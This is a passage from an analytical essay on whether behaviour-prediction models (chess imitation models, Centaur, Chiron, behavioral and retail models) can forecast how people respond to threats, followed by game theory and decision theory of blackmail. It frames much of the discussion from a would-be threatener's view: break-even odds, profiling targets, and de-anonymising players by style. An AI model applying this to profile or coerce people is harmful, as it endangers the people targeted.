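*Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020) introduced Maia, a chess program trained to predict the move a person would make instead of the best move. Its developers trained separate versions for players at different ratings, from 1100 to 1900. The newest version, Maia-3, predicts 57.1% of moves correctly, according to *Chessformer* (2026). It is given the recent positions and both players' ratings, but nothing else about the players. Since a position often allows 30 or more legal moves, the situation on the board evidently accounts for much of what people do.

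McIlroy-Young, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Models of Individual Behavior in Chess*, trained Maia further on one player's games at a time to see how much a personal record improves its predictions. They did this for 400 players who had each played at least 20,000 games on the website Lichess, and for smaller groups who had played fewer. They ignored the first five moves by each side because players repeat the same openings.

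| Games the player had played | Maia for players of that strength | Maia tuned to the player | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 52.7% | 49.7% | −3.0 |
| 5,000 | 53.2% | 55.0% | +1.8 |
| 10,000 | 52.8% | 55.6% | +2.8 |
| 20,000 | 52.4% | 56.4% | +4.0 |
| 40,000 | 52.8% | 58.0% | +5.2 |

Tuning the model on 1,000 of one player's games made its predictions worse, probably because it learned chance patterns specific to those games. With 40,000 games, which contain more than a million of the player's decisions, it predicted about five more moves correctly in every hundred.

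Fewer than 1% of Lichess players have played 5,000 games, which takes about 1,000 hours. *Learning to Imitate with Less* (Tang, Jiao and colleagues, 2025) therefore describes a method that needs less data. The researchers first trained a model on many players with long histories. For a new player, the system starts from a blend of the known players with the most similar styles, then adjusts to the new player's own games. With only 20 games, it predicted 53.2% of moves, compared with 51.4% for a model of players at the same level. With 500 games, accuracy rose only slightly, to 53.7%.

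Other evidence suggests that the gain from knowing the player comes early and stays small. Carlson (2026), in *Matilda*, added a short code for each player's style to a system built on Maia-3. For a new player, the code started to help after about 60 decisions, or two games. Carlson measured the benefit with a score that penalises a model for giving a low probability to the move the player made. Knowing the player improved this score by 0.4% for players rated above 2500 and by 1.4% for those between 1000 and 1250. Carlson attributes the difference to weaker players choosing from a wider range of moves that seem reasonable to them.

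Some of the moves that these models miss may be unpredictable. Tang and colleagues note that the same player doesn't always make the same move in the same position, and *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors* (2026) criticises move accuracy for ignoring this variability. The variability sets a retest ceiling in chess too, but the ceiling is hard to measure because positions rarely recur after the opening. By the time each side had made 15 moves, only 0.02% of the positions in McIlroy-Young's test games had also appeared in the player's training games.

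### When a player gives up

Resigning is the closest thing in chess to yielding. In *Temporal Conditioning for Human Behavioral Cloning in Chess*, Dziwniel and Lu (2026) trained a model to predict resignations from the position, the players' ratings and the time on both clocks. In their test data, players resigned in about 0.5% of 1.5 million positions.

The model caught 45% of the resignations. It flagged about 11,500 positions, of which about 3,400 (29%) were resignations. Always predicting that the player would carry on would produce fewer errors overall, about 7,500 instead of 12,300. The researchers had set up the training to penalise missed resignations heavily, which encourages false alarms. But a flag raises the chance of resignation from 0.5% to 29%. Under the break-even formula, that would be enough for a threat that needs only a low chance of success, though far too little for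 one that needs 90%.

### Why it is easier to recognise a player than to predict a move

The models tuned to individual players could also identify who had played a set of games. McIlroy-Young and colleagues took 100 games by one of their 400 players, ran all 400 personal models on them, and picked the model that predicted the most moves. It belonged to the right player 98% of the time, compared with 0.25% for random guessing. Leaving out each side's first five moves lowered accuracy only to 95%. Accuracy was higher, at 99%, when the researchers used only the players' blunders.

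Tang and colleagues' system needed 20 games from each player to identify 89% of players from a list of 1,100, all of whom it had been trained to recognise from other games. A model can recognise a player's style this well and still predict barely half of the player's moves.

Suppose a personal model predicts 55% of its own player's moves and 50% of anyone else's. After n moves, the right model should be ahead of a wrong one by 0.05 × n correct predictions. Chance typically shifts either model's count by about 0.5 × √n. The lead compared with this random variation is therefore

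(0.05 × n) / (0.5 × √n) = 0.1 × √n.

For a single move this is 0.1, so one move is almost no help in identifying the player. For one game of 40 moves it is 0.6, still too small to be reliable. For 100 games it is 6.3, a lead that chance would almost never produce. Recognizing a player relies on combining thousands of weak clues, which isn't possible when predicting only the next move.

McIlroy-Young and colleagues prove a more cautious result that covers the whole list of candidates. If personal models do better by a fraction ε on their own player than on others, the right model among N will come first with a probability of at least 1 − δ once the number of moves is greater than

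(24/ε²) × (ln N + ln(1/δ)),

where ln is the natural logarithm. In the example ε is 0.1, since 55% is a tenth more than 50%. For 400 players and a 90% chance of success, the formula gives about 19,900 moves, or 500 games. That is a safe upper limit, and the experiments needed far fewer. Because N appears only as a logarithm, a much longer list makes little difference. With 40,000 players instead of 400, the number of moves rises only to about 31,000.

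Recognition is also easier because the answer is on a fixed list, as Tang and colleagues note, whereas predicting a move may mean dealing with an entirely new position.

In his reply to Mischel, Epstein made the same point about personality traits, which predict the average of many acts much better than a single act. A system's ability to identify someone from their writing or their chess is weak evidence that it can predict how they will respond to a threat. But it could help a blackmailer find out who is behind an anonymous account, a risk that McIlroy-Young and colleagues warn about.

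### Centaur and psychology experiments

A model trained on chess can predict only chess moves. In 2025 Marcel Binz and colleagues introduced a more general model, Centaur, in *Nature*. They fine-tuned a language model on people's choices in 160 psychology experiments. In many of these, participants choose repeatedly, for example between two gambling machines. Centaur predicts a person's next choice from a written account of the task and their choices so far.

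Its developers tested it on people whose choices they had left out of the training data, and it generally predicted those choices better than the specialised models psychologists had built for each task. They also tested it on tasks with a new story or changed rules, and on some new kinds of task. This is a harder test than predicting new people's choices in a familiar task, though all the tasks were still laboratory ones.

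One criticism of models like Centaur is that they may not have learned much about how people decide. In *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour*, Ye, Huo and colleagues (2026) cite Centaur when they argue that such models can learn shortcuts that work on the training tasks but carry over poorly to others. For instance, someone who has picked the left-hand machine nine times in a row will probably pick it again, and a model can learn this without using the description of the task. Digital twins built on Centaur did poorly, and worse than those built on GPT-4.1. This fits the criticism, because the twins had to answer varied questions about a person instead of continuing a series of similar choices. Someone predicting a response to a threat would usually have no such series either.

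### Chiron

Ye and colleagues tried to avoid these shortcuts with a model of their own, Chiron, which they released in November 2026. They fine-tuned Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a language model that anyone can download, on three tasks at once:

- measuring a person's traits from their writing or questionnaire answers;
- predicting answers that the researchers had held back from a person's record;
- simulating how groups of people respond in experiments.

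The idea is that learning to measure traits should help the model predict answers, because both tasks use the same internal summary of the person.

The first task covers 109 psychological constructs, or qualities, such as conscientiousness, anxiety and willingness to take risks. One is submissiveness, defined as a tendency to yield one's decisions and needs to others, which someone making a threat would want to know about. Writing by real people with matching test scores exists for only a few of the constructs. For the rest, the researchers had one AI write thousands of first-person stories and another judge which of two stories showed more of the quality. They could compare Chiron's scores from real people's writing with those people's own test scores for nine constructs, which did not include submissiveness.

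For those nine, the correlation between Chiron's scores and people's own averaged 0.39, compared with 0.32 to 0.35 for general language models. The correlation was highest, at 0.64, for anxiety in texts about the Covid pandemic, where people were writing about what worried them. For the Big Five personality traits, judged from Reddit posts, it was between 0.25 and 0.34. That is no better than Kosinski and colleagues achieved with Facebook Likes in 2013, although the personality tests were different.

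Chiron did better on the second task. Across 29 datasets, it predicted 50.4% of the withheld answers exactly. Three leading general models (GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash) were given the same information about each person, with step-by-step reasoning switched off, and predicted between 39.3% and 41.8%. Most of Chiron's advantage came from datasets it had been trained on.

| Domains | Chiron | Best general model |
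|---|---|---|
| 25 used to train its predictions, with new people | 52.2% | 42.5% |
| 4 held back from that training | 39.1% | 37.0% |
| One of those 4, the SAPA personality test | 34.3% | 34.0% |

The SAPA test deserves its own row because it was the only one of the four held-back questionnaires for which Chiron had seen no human answers. Ye and colleagues had used people's answers to the other three in the trait-measuring task. On SAPA, Chiron's lead was too small to distinguish from chance.

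Part of Chiron's lead in the familiar domains may come from having learned how people usually answer each question, rather than from predicting individuals better. It was trained on as many as 12,000 people's answers to the same questionnaire, while the general models had no such examples. Comparing Chiron with a method that predicts the most common answer for everyone would test this, but Ye and colleagues compared it only with other language models. In the interview study, that method did nearly as well as a language model given demographic facts.

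### What counts as a choice

The paper on Chiron describes its data as 1.4 million "atomic behavioural decisions", but they are mostly survey answers rather than records of what people did. Of the 29 domains, 23 are questionnaires or surveys, and the answers had no consequences for the people who gave them. A typical item, from the World Values Survey, is a question about how justifiable it is to cheat on taxes.

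The other six domains use people's writing, but the model still doesn't have to predict an action. In five, the target is a label or a test answer, such as the mental-health condition associated with a Twitter account. In the sixth, an AI extracted statements about habits and preferences from blogs, hid a quarter of them and wrote multiple-choice questions about the hidden ones. Chiron answered 89% of these correctly, compared with 68% for the best general model. Chiron had trained on thousands of bloggers' questions written the same way, so it may have learned something about how the AI writes questions as well as about bloggers.

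The third task, predicting how a change in a situation affects a group, is closer to something a threatener could use. Ye and colleagues tested Chiron on 15 experiments left out of its training. It got the direction of the effect right 90% of the time, compared with 79% to 83% for the general models. Its estimates of effect size were off by an average of 0.22 standard deviations, compared with 1.3 to 3.9 for the three leading models. This is a real improvement on the interview simulations, which exaggerated effects, but the experiments used written scenarios, so Chiron would be predicting what people say they would do.

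### Adding traits to a profile

In *Decoding the Human Factor*, Yellin, Ezra and colleagues (2026) tried to predict decisions in situations of conflict, pressure and high stakes. They recruited volunteers through an app, aiming for 2,500, mostly in the United States and some in Israel. The volunteers took a long series of psychological tests, and the researchers reduced the results to 74 traits. The volunteers also answered questions about some of 55 scenarios, which were about a major event in the person's life, the past year or an imagined situation.

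The researchers then fine-tuned a small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, to predict a person's answers from their traits, and called the result the Large Behavioral Model. They trained it on three quarters of the scenarios and tested it on the rest. Most questions had five possible answers, so random guessing would be right about 20% of the time.

| Traits in the profile | Large Behavioral Model | Llama without the extra training | Claude 4.5 Sonnet |
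|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 48.0% | 42.7% | 46.4% |
| 10 | 56.4% | 42.4% | 46.8% |
| 20 | 62.2% | 42.7% | 46.0% |
| 40 | 61.5% | 42.8% | 47.2% |
| 74 | 62.8% | 42.7% | 46.8% |

With only the Big Five traits, the fine-tuned model was about as accurate as Claude. Its accuracy rose a lot as the researchers added traits, then leveled off at about 20. The general models gained almost nothing from the longer profiles. This fits the finding that ordinary statistical formulas got more useful information from the Twin-2K-500 records than the digital twins did, and it suggests that prompted models fail to use some of the useful information about a person.

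An accuracy of 62% is less impressive than the comparison with 20% suggests, because some answers were much more common than others. Yellin and colleagues also report balanced accuracy, which counts each possible answer equally, so a model can't score well just by giving the most common one. Under this measure, the untrained Llama's score drops from 42% to 24%, close to guessing, and the score of the fine-tuned model with five traits drops from 48% to 31%.

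One of the paper's examples is unusually close to a threat. The model has to predict whether a man refused, complied or did something in between when colleagues or managers pressured him to break a rule. He writes that his manager wanted work that would fail an inspection. The model also receives his answers to other questions about the event. He says that refusing would have caused significant friction, and that what he did caused only "mild, temporary discomfort" in the relationship. A reader could guess from those two answers that he probably didn't refuse. Every model had this kind of information, so it doesn't explain why the fine-tuned one did best, but someone making a threat would not have it before making a demand.

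The researchers also describe holding back scenarios from training, but not people, so the same volunteers may have appeared in both training and testing. If they did, the model could have learned to recognise some of them by their profiles and recall how they had answered other scenarios. The chess results show that recognising someone can be much easier than predicting their choices. A test on new volunteers would show how much of the gain remains. All the answers also come from memory or imagination, as Yellin and colleagues acknowledge, so they may not match what people really did or would do.

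### What people buy

A retail model with almost the same name avoids that last problem because it learns from real purchases. Modecrua, Pachtrachai and Kraisingkorn (2026), in *Large Behavior Model*, trained a language model on about 160,000 transactions by 1,500 customers to predict what a customer will buy and how they will respond to a discount.

They tried training a separate version for each customer. An individual version could beat one for a group of similar customers, but typically only with 80 to 300 examples of that customer's decisions, and it didn't work for customers with little or no history. So they used the group versions, with a summary of each customer's shopping habits in the prompt.

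The model's accuracy depended on what was in the prompt. On one set of difficult purchase predictions, it did little better than chance without evidence about similar products. Adding the names of similar items brought its accuracy to about 60%, and one clear line about the similarity raised it to 96%, compared with 73% for GPT-5.5. Training evidently taught the model how to use such evidence but could not make up for its absence. For a threat, the equivalent evidence would be a note on how the target had responded to similar demands, but most targets have no such history.

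### Outside the training situations

None of these datasets seems to contain people's responses to serious threats, recorded as they happened. Chess players risk only a few rating points, and the psychology experiments posed no serious threat. The closest material is the recollections of pressure at work in the Large Behavioral Model's data. Police and response firms have records of real extortion, but the largest of the Dutch ransomware samples has 430 cases with a known outcome, far less data than these models were trained on. It also describes victims' backups and insurance in more detail than it describes the people who made the decisions.

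A model trained on many ordinary decisions may still fail to predict responses to threats. Time pressure in chess shows one way this can happen. Maia's developers exclude from its training every position after a player's clock first falls below 30 seconds, because they regard such moves as noise. Dziwniel and Lu kept these positions and trained two otherwise similar models, one with information about the clock and one without.

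The researchers then looked at real positions in which the player had less than 5% of the original time left. Players blundered on 11.6% of these moves, the model with clock information on 11.4%, and the model without it on 9.5%. When the researchers kept the same positions but changed the first model's clock input to show plenty of time, its blunder rate fell to 9.0%. The model without clock information had learned an average of calm and hurried play, so it blundered less often than players who were short of time.

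Pressure did not make the players less predictable, however. The model with the clock correctly predicted 59% of moves in severe time trouble, compared with 55% when players had plenty of time. The positions may also have been easier to predict, since time runs short late in the game. The model needed the relevant fact and enough examples to learn its effect. A chess model can learn how the clock affects play from millions of recorded moves. A developer can also add the words "he is being blackmailed" to a prompt, but if the training data contain no blackmail, the model has to infer the effect from other situations.

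That inference could even be the opposite of what happens. A model trained on questionnaires might well predict that agreeable people would refuse to hurt a stranger, but agreeable people tended to give stronger shocks under pressure from the French television host.

The target of a threat may also respond differently depending on who makes it. The evidence on predicting this is more encouraging. In *Amadeus*, Hanna (2026) built models of eight elite chess players, including Magnus Carlsen and Hikaru Nakamura, using only their games against people outside the group, then had the models play one another and compared the results with 1,609 real games between the same players. One method mainly brought the mix of wins, draws and losses closer to that of the real games, and another mainly improved the match in openings.

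Under the second method, the correct pairing of the eight models with the eight players matched the real openings better than any of the other 40,319 possible pairings. The models had therefore captured something individual that carried over to opponents they had never faced. But the match was only partial, it concerned frequencies over many games, and the test involved only chess.

To test whether anything similar holds for threats, researchers would have to leave an entire kind of pressure out of the training data. For example, they could train a model on laboratory games and fraud, then test it on ransomware. The 430 Dutch cases are probably too few to train a large model, but they are enough for a first test.

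## People who know they are being predicted

The chess players and survey volunteers had no reason to mislead the models that predicted them. But the target of a threat may know that the threatener is predicting their response, and may gain by making the prediction wrong.

### Matching pennies

In matching pennies, two players each secretly turn a coin to heads or tails, then reveal their coins together. One wins if the coins match and the other wins if they differ, so the first is in effect trying to predict the second's choice.

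If the second player shows heads with probability h and the predictor guesses heads with probability g, the guess is right with probability

g × h + (1 − g) × (1 − h).

When h is one half, this comes to g/2 + (1 − g)/2, which is one half whatever g is. If the player tosses a fair coin and shows whatever it lands on, a predictor who has read her diaries and interviewed her friends will still win only half the rounds, because her choice doesn't depend on anything the predictor has learned.

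Any other way of choosing gives the predictor a chance to win more than half the rounds. If she shows heads 60% of the time, a predictor who always guesses heads wins 60% of the rounds. If she shows heads half the time but strictly alternates, a predictor who notices will win every round.

### Guessing machines

People are bad at inventing random sequences. *Humans fail to outwit adaptive rock, paper, scissors opponents* (Brockbank and Vul, 2021) reviews research in which people making up coin flips balanced heads and tails too evenly, avoided runs such as three heads in a row, and switched too often.

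In the 1950s, David Hagelbarger and Claude Shannon at Bell Labs built machines that exploited such habits in the game of matching pennies. *On Hagelbarger's and Shannon's matching pennies playing machines* (Breazu, Volovici and colleagues, 2020) describes how the machines worked. Hagelbarger's machine distinguished eight situations, based on whether it had won or lost each of the last two rounds and whether it had repeated or switched its choice between them. For each situation, it kept a running count, from −3 to +3, of whether repeating or switching would have won. If it had won the last two times it was in that situation, it followed the count. If it had won only one of them, it followed the count 75% of the time. If it had lost both, it chose at random, which limited how much an opponent could gain by working out its habits.

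The machine won 5,218 of 9,795 rounds, or 53.3%, a record cited in *Beating humans in a penny-matching game by leveraging cognitive hierarchy theory* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2019). That is about 320 more wins than half the rounds, and chance alone would rarely produce even 100 more.

Shannon's machine used about half as many relays. It recorded only whether the opponent had repeated or switched the last two times each situation came up. If the opponent had done the same thing both times, the machine bet on it happening again, and otherwise it guessed at random. When the two machines played each other, Shannon's won by about 55 rounds to 45. (This doesn't show how well it would have done against people.)

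Neither machine had a profile of its opponent. A few numbers about the current game were enough for a small advantage.

### Newer opponents

Tian and colleagues took a more psychological approach and based their program on the assumption that people reason in steps. A player might expect the opponent to repeat the last choice and respond to that, or expect the opponent to be thinking the same way and respond to that. The program updates its estimate each round of how this player changes approach after winning or losing.

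Thirty volunteers played 150 rounds against this program and 150 against one that chose at random, without knowing that the two differed. The first program beat 27 of them. On average, the volunteers roughly broke even against the random one.

A program could beat 27 people out of 30 with a small advantage on each guess, because small advantages add up over 150 rounds. If it guessed each choice correctly 55% of the time, it would win nearly nine such games in ten. The result is therefore compatible with an advantage not much larger than that of Hagelbarger's machine.

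Brockbank and Vul tested which of their own patterns people can break. They had 192 students play 300 rounds of rock, paper, scissors against one of eight programs, each of which exploited a different kind of pattern. The two simplest programs tracked only how a player's choice tended to relate to the previous round, such as whether the player repeated a move. Most students beat them (17 of 21 against one and 22 of 26 against the other), and they could do so only by learning to anticipate the program. The two most successful programs tracked combinations of earlier events, such as the player's last two moves. Only 4 of 20 students broke even against one of these, and 4 of 26 against the other.

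The students hadn't been told how their opponents worked, so people who know that a program is exploiting them might do better. Brockbank and Vul cite experiments in which people became more random when they faced an opponent or got detailed feedback on their sequences. Professional tennis players and footballers also vary their serves and penalty kicks fairly randomly. But *Repeated rock, paper, scissors play reveals limits in adaptive sequential behavior* (2024) notes that people often try to outwit an opponent when they would be safer playing at random.

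Language models may be better than people at finding such patterns. In *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs* (Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues, 2026), several models played against 15 programs that people had already faced. Two of the programs exploited the people but not Gemini 2.5 or GPT-5.1, which were among the most advanced models when the study began. The data suggest that people mostly tracked which moves an opponent favoured overall, while these models tracked which move tended to follow which. The models did not play against people, so we don't know how often they would win.

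### Predicting a single choice

All these methods need many rounds against the same player, but someone making a threat usually gets only one. The stakes can still make a single choice predictable. *Do Language Models Mix?* (Foster, 2026) uses a version of matching pennies in which the player who wants to match can earn four times as much by matching on one side as on the other. In theory, this player should still choose each side half the time, because the opponent would exploit any preference for the better-paid side. When two economists tested the game on people, 96% of those in this role chose the better-paid side. Someone who predicted that choice from the prizes alone would have been right almost every time.

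Someone who delegates the decision to a language model has the same problem. Foster tested six models, and when they reasoned before answering, they chose the better-paid side at least 95% of the time. Foster also told them to choose between two options with stated probabilities. Without a tool for generating random numbers, they almost always picked the more likely option. If a company instructs an AI agent to refuse one demand in ten, the agent may therefore almost never refuse. An opponent who learns this from one copy could use it against everyone who relies on the same model.

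With a random-number tool, all six models followed the stated probabilities closely. People can randomise their choices just as easily by rolling dice. Pavlovic, Seidel and Yahia (2015) point out in *Testing Randomness by Matching Pennies* that randomising one's own moves can be easy, but detecting that an opponent's moves are not random can be arbitrarily hard.

### Refusing about one demand in nine

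A target doesn't have to be as unpredictable as a coin to make a threat unprofitable. With the earlier gain of 100 and loss of 900, the break-even probability is 90%. Suppose the target lets a random number decide and refuses 11% of the time. On average the threat then brings in

0.89 × 100 − 0.11 × 900 = 89 − 99 = −10.

The best forecast is still that the person will yield. It is right 89% of the time, but a threatener who acts on it loses money. A better profile can't help, because the response depends on a random number that the profile can't predict.

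The method works only when the threatener loses a lot from a refusal. If the threatener loses 100, the target has to refuse more than half the time to deter the threat. If the threatener loses 1, a target who refuses 98% of the time is still worth threatening. The ransomware gang in the earlier calculation breaks even when 6% of victims pay, so victims who decided at random whether to pay would do little to deter it.

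Randomising can also lose the target money. In the extortion example, Alice demands $1,000 from Bob and can destroy his $10,000. Suppose that destroying it would cost her $9,000 and that she is bound to do it if he refuses. She too then needs to be 90% sure that he will pay. If Bob always pays, he loses $1,000. If he refuses 11% of the time, he loses 0.11 × 10,000 + 0.89 × 1,000 = $1,990 on average. He gains from the plan only if Alice hears of it beforehand, believes it and leaves him alone. Once her demand has arrived, he would do better to pay than to randomise, and if she expects that, she will threaten him anyway. A player in matching pennies has no such reason to stop randomising, because heads and tails are equally good against an opponent who randomises evenly.

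### Bluffing and binding oneself

Bob could tell Alice that he will never pay. The political scientist James Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, explains why she might not believe him. Fearon asks why states fight when a settlement would spare both sides the losses of a war. One reason is that each side knows more than the other about its own strength and willingness to fight, and each can get better terms by exaggerating them, so honest warnings are hard to tell from bluffs.

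Suppose that 80% of targets would yield, but every target announces that they will refuse. The announcement contains no information, so the forecast should stay at 80%. Now suppose that targets can do something risky, such as staking their reputation on refusing, and that 90% of real refusers would do it but only 10% of yielders would. Among 100 targets, 18 refusers and 8 yielders would do it, so a target who does it has only a 31% chance of yielding. The threatener learns from this signal because most bluffers won't take the risk.

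Targets may also want to hide their strength. Fearon notes that a state may conceal its military capabilities to keep an advantage in a war. The threatener may then expect the target to yield when it won't. Ransomware victims have a reason to hide their insurance, since attackers demand more from insured victims.

Such deception makes a profile less reliable in the parts that the target controls. Bank records and private messages from before the target expected a threat are harder to fake, although people who know that profilers use such records may start to manage them too.

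Targets can make themselves unable to yield instead of claiming that they will refuse. The economist Thomas Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that a bargainer can gain power by giving up options. If a shopkeeper keeps the takings in a safe that staff can't open and puts up a notice about it, robbers have less reason to threaten the staff. The notice matters as much as the safe, since a robber who doesn't know about the safe will make the threat anyway. The commitment also has to be hard to undo.

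Shopkeepers who do this have made themselves completely predictable, and they want robbers to predict them correctly. Being predicted never helps a player in matching pennies, but the target of a threat benefits when the threatener correctly predicts a refusal. Targets therefore have a reason to prove that they would refuse, or to hide that they would yield.

Committing oneself to refuse a threat is risky if the threatener isn't deterred. Post and Baram thought Saddam's public vows over Kuwait had made it impossible for him to retreat without disgrace. If so, the vows made him more likely to refuse the coalition's ultimatum but didn't prevent it, because the coalition was prepared to fight.

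### Defying a prediction by thinking

A person who decides by rolling dice is unpredictable to anyone who can't foresee how the dice will land. The philosopher Michael Scriven argued in *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior* (1965) that people could also make themselves unpredictable by reasoning alone, even if human behaviour follows strict laws.

Scriven imagines someone whose strongest wish is to prove a prediction wrong. If the predictor announces the prediction, this person does the opposite. Keeping it secret may not help, because a person with the same facts, laws of behaviour and ability to calculate as the predictor can repeat the calculation and do something else.

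In *Scriven on Human Unpredictability* (1966), David Lewis and Jane Richardson found a gap in this argument. Scriven assumed that the predictor and the person could both do enough calculation, but how much each needs depends on how much the other does. In a simple version, let P be the amount of calculation the predictor does and A the amount the person does. To predict the decision, the predictor has to follow all of the person's reasoning and do a little more, so P must be greater than A. To defy the prediction, the person has to repeat everything the predictor does, so A must be at least as large as P. These conditions can't both be met, so the predictor, the person or both will run out of time. If only the person does, the prediction may well succeed.

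Scriven's argument therefore shows that nobody can predict a defiant person who can work out the prediction in time. It doesn't rule out predicting a defiant person who has less computing power than the predictor. Keeping the prediction secret isn't enough to stop a target from working it out, but few targets could do so, since they would need the threatener's data, model and computers.

However, a threat can reveal the prediction without any calculation. If Alice makes a threat only when she is 90% sure that it will work, Bob can infer from her demand that she expects him to pay. If Bob cared most about proving her wrong, he would refuse. But if Alice learned this in advance, she wouldn't threaten him. Most targets are also unlike Scriven's person, because they care more about their money or their files than about surprising a forecaster.

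### Forecasts that people have heard

Public forecasts have a related problem, because people who hear them may change what they do. The economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani proved in *The Predictability of Social Events* (1954) that a published forecast can still come true under fairly general conditions.

A public forecast can come true even if it changes how people respond. Suppose the police announce that a share x of ransomware victims will pay this year, and let f(x) be the share who actually pay after hearing the forecast. The forecast is correct if f(x) = x. Both shares lie between 0 and 1, so f(x) − x is at least 0 when x = 0 and at most 0 when x = 1. If f is continuous, meaning that a small change in the forecast never makes the outcome jump, then f(x) − x must equal 0 for at least one x from 0 to 1, and that forecast would be correct.

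For example, suppose that half the victims would pay if the police predicted that none would, and that each ten points added to the forecast makes more victims resist, lowering the share who pay by four points. Then the share who pay after a forecast of x is f(x) = 0.5 − 0.4x. If the police forecast 50%, only 30% would pay, but if they forecast about 36%, about 36% would pay.

The proof shows that a correct forecast exists, but the police could find it only if they knew how victims react. Continuity is plausible for a large group, where a slightly different forecast changes only a few people's minds, but it can fail for a single person. Suppose Bob refuses whenever the announced chance of his paying is 50% or more, and pays whenever it is lower. His behaviour jumps at 50%, and no announced probability is correct.

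If Bob's chance of paying instead falls smoothly from 100% to 0% as the forecast rises from 45% to 55%, there is again a correct forecast. It is 50%, which is useless to a threatener who needs 90%.

Keeping the forecast secret avoids this difficulty because nobody can react to it. People who hear a forecast and aren't trying to defy it may help it come true. For example, victims who hear that most others pay may become more willing to pay themselves, in which case more than one forecast could be correct, depending on which one they hear.

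### Two players learning to predict each other

In *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents* (2001), Dean Foster (not the Foster who tested the language models) and Peyton Young consider two perfectly rational players who repeatedly play a game such as matching pennies. Foster and Young change the prizes by small random amounts at the start, and neither player knows the other's exact prizes. Each player tries to predict the other's next move from earlier ones, and plays the best response.

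Foster and Young prove that there are games of this kind in which the players can't learn to predict each other, whatever learning method they use. Their forecasts will sometimes be far from the true probabilities, however long they play.

The main reason is that a perfectly rational player chooses at random only when both options are exactly equally good. When the prizes are slightly altered, the options are almost never exactly equal, so each player nearly always has one best choice. If both players had learned to predict well, each would know the other's next move. In matching pennies, one of them would then expect to lose and would switch, making the other's forecast wrong.

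The theorem depends on perfect rationality, and real players make mistakes. In a 2003 paper, Foster and Young showed that players who are almost rational can learn to predict each other well most of the time. The theorem also doesn't rule out a program like Hagelbarger's predicting people, because their habits are not perfectly rational responses.

Keeping forecasts secret makes little difference here, because the players reveal them only through their moves. But a target has nothing to react to if the threatener studies the target's old records and does nothing the target can observe. With a single threat, there are also no earlier rounds to learn from, so the theorem is more relevant to rivals who threaten each other repeatedly, such as two hostile governments.

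The two sides in a threat rarely have interests as opposed as those in matching pennies, where one player's gain is always the other's loss. Carrying out a threat usually harms both sides. If a government would refuse a demand and its rival would regret making it, both benefit if the rival predicts the refusal before making the demand.

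## Blackmail by a predictor: from mechanical blackmail to Roko's basilisk

A threatener who could foresee every refusal would never threaten anyone who would refuse. Some decision theorists conclude that targets should refuse even after receiving a threat, when refusing would harm them far more than paying. Their argument rests on how accurate the predictor is and whether the prediction depends on what the target decides.

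### Mechanical blackmail

The best-known version is in *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017). A blackmailer has information that incriminates both her and the target. She has written a program that will publish it, at a cost of $1,000,000 to each of them, unless the target sends her $1,000 within 24 hours. Once the program is running, she can't stop it. She starts it only if she predicts that the target will pay, and her predictions are never wrong. The target receives the program's letter and must decide whether to pay.

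| | Target | Blackmailer |
|---|---|---|
| She never starts the program | 0 | 0 |
| She starts it and he pays | −$1,000 | +$1,000 |
| She starts it and he refuses | −$1,000,000 | −$1,000,000 |

Under causal decision theory, people should choose the act with the best effects. The program is already running, so the target should pay, because paying costs him $1,000 and refusing costs him $1,000,000. Under evidential decision theory, people should choose the act that would be the best news about the outcome. Once he has the letter, refusing would be much worse news than paying, so he should again pay. A blackmailer who knows that he follows either theory therefore knows she can safely threaten him.

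Yudkowsky and Soares propose a third theory, functional decision theory (FDT), which treats a decision as the output of a procedure, much as 7,336 is the output of adding 6,288 and 1,048. To predict the target, the blackmailer has to work out what his procedure will produce. If it produces "refuse" in response to the letter, she must have predicted that, and she would not have started the program. The target therefore compares losing $1,000 with never having received a letter. He prefers the second, so he refuses, even after receiving the letter. The blackmailer foresees this and does not start the program.

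The prediction matches the decision because both come from the same procedure, just as two calculators give the same answer to the same sum, so nothing has to travel back in time. A target who follows one of the other theories would be willing to pay to bind himself in advance to refuse, as the shopkeeper does with the safe that staff can't open. Someone who follows FDT acts as if he had already bound himself.

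Causal and evidential decision theory lead to different choices in a related case. A predictor who never lies finds out whether a man's house has termites, which would cost him $1,000,000. She writes to ask for $1,000 only if exactly one of two things is true: the house has no termites and he will pay, or it has termites and he won't. Once he has the letter, paying would be good news, because it would mean that the house has no termites, so under evidential decision theory he should pay. Under causal decision theory and FDT he should keep his money, because paying has no effect on whether the house has termites. The predictor can take his money without threatening him because she knows how he responds to good news. In an earlier version, from Soares and Fallenstein's *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015), the victim is an AI that trades shares, and the predictor is a researcher who has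 its source code.

### A blackmailer who makes mistakes

Real blackmailers are not perfect predictors. If a blackmailer gains $1,000 when the victim pays and loses $1,000,000 when the victim refuses, the break-even probability of payment is 1,000,000/1,001,000, or just over 99.9%. To profit, the blackmailer needs more than 1,000 payments for every refusal.

Suppose that 95% of people would pay. Blackmail would still be risky for her, because she would get only 19 payments for every refusal. If she uses a profile that flags 80% of the people who would pay, she makes money only if it flags fewer than about 1.5% of those who would refuse.

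The target can do a similar calculation. Let a be the chance that she threatens him if he is someone who would pay, and b the chance that she threatens him if he is someone who would refuse. Being a payer then costs him a × $1,000 on average, and being a refuser costs him b × $1,000,000. Refusing is the cheaper policy if

b < a / 1,000.

Yudkowsky and Soares give an example in which the blackmailer always threatens payers and mistakenly threatens 0.09% of refusers. Refusing costs $900 on average and paying costs $1,000, so FDT still recommends refusing. If her error rate were 0.11%, refusing would cost $1,100 and FDT would recommend paying. (They print 0.011%, which must be a slip, since the average loss would then be only $110.)

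The profile that flags 80% of payers and 1.5% of refusers is just accurate enough for the blackmailer to make a small profit. A target facing her would lose $800 on average as a payer and $15,000 as a refuser, so he should pay even under FDT. The well-known advice to refuse therefore holds in this case only against a predictor who almost never mistakes a refuser for a payer. None of the profiles or digital twins in the earlier sections is nearly that accurate.

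Refusing makes more sense when the demand is large compared with the harm. It loses less than paying if b/a is smaller than the demand divided by the harm. If Alice demands $9,000 from Bob and threatens to destroy his $10,000, b only has to be below 0.9 × a, so refusing can be the better policy even if she predicts him only a little better than chance.

### Refusing once the letter has arrived

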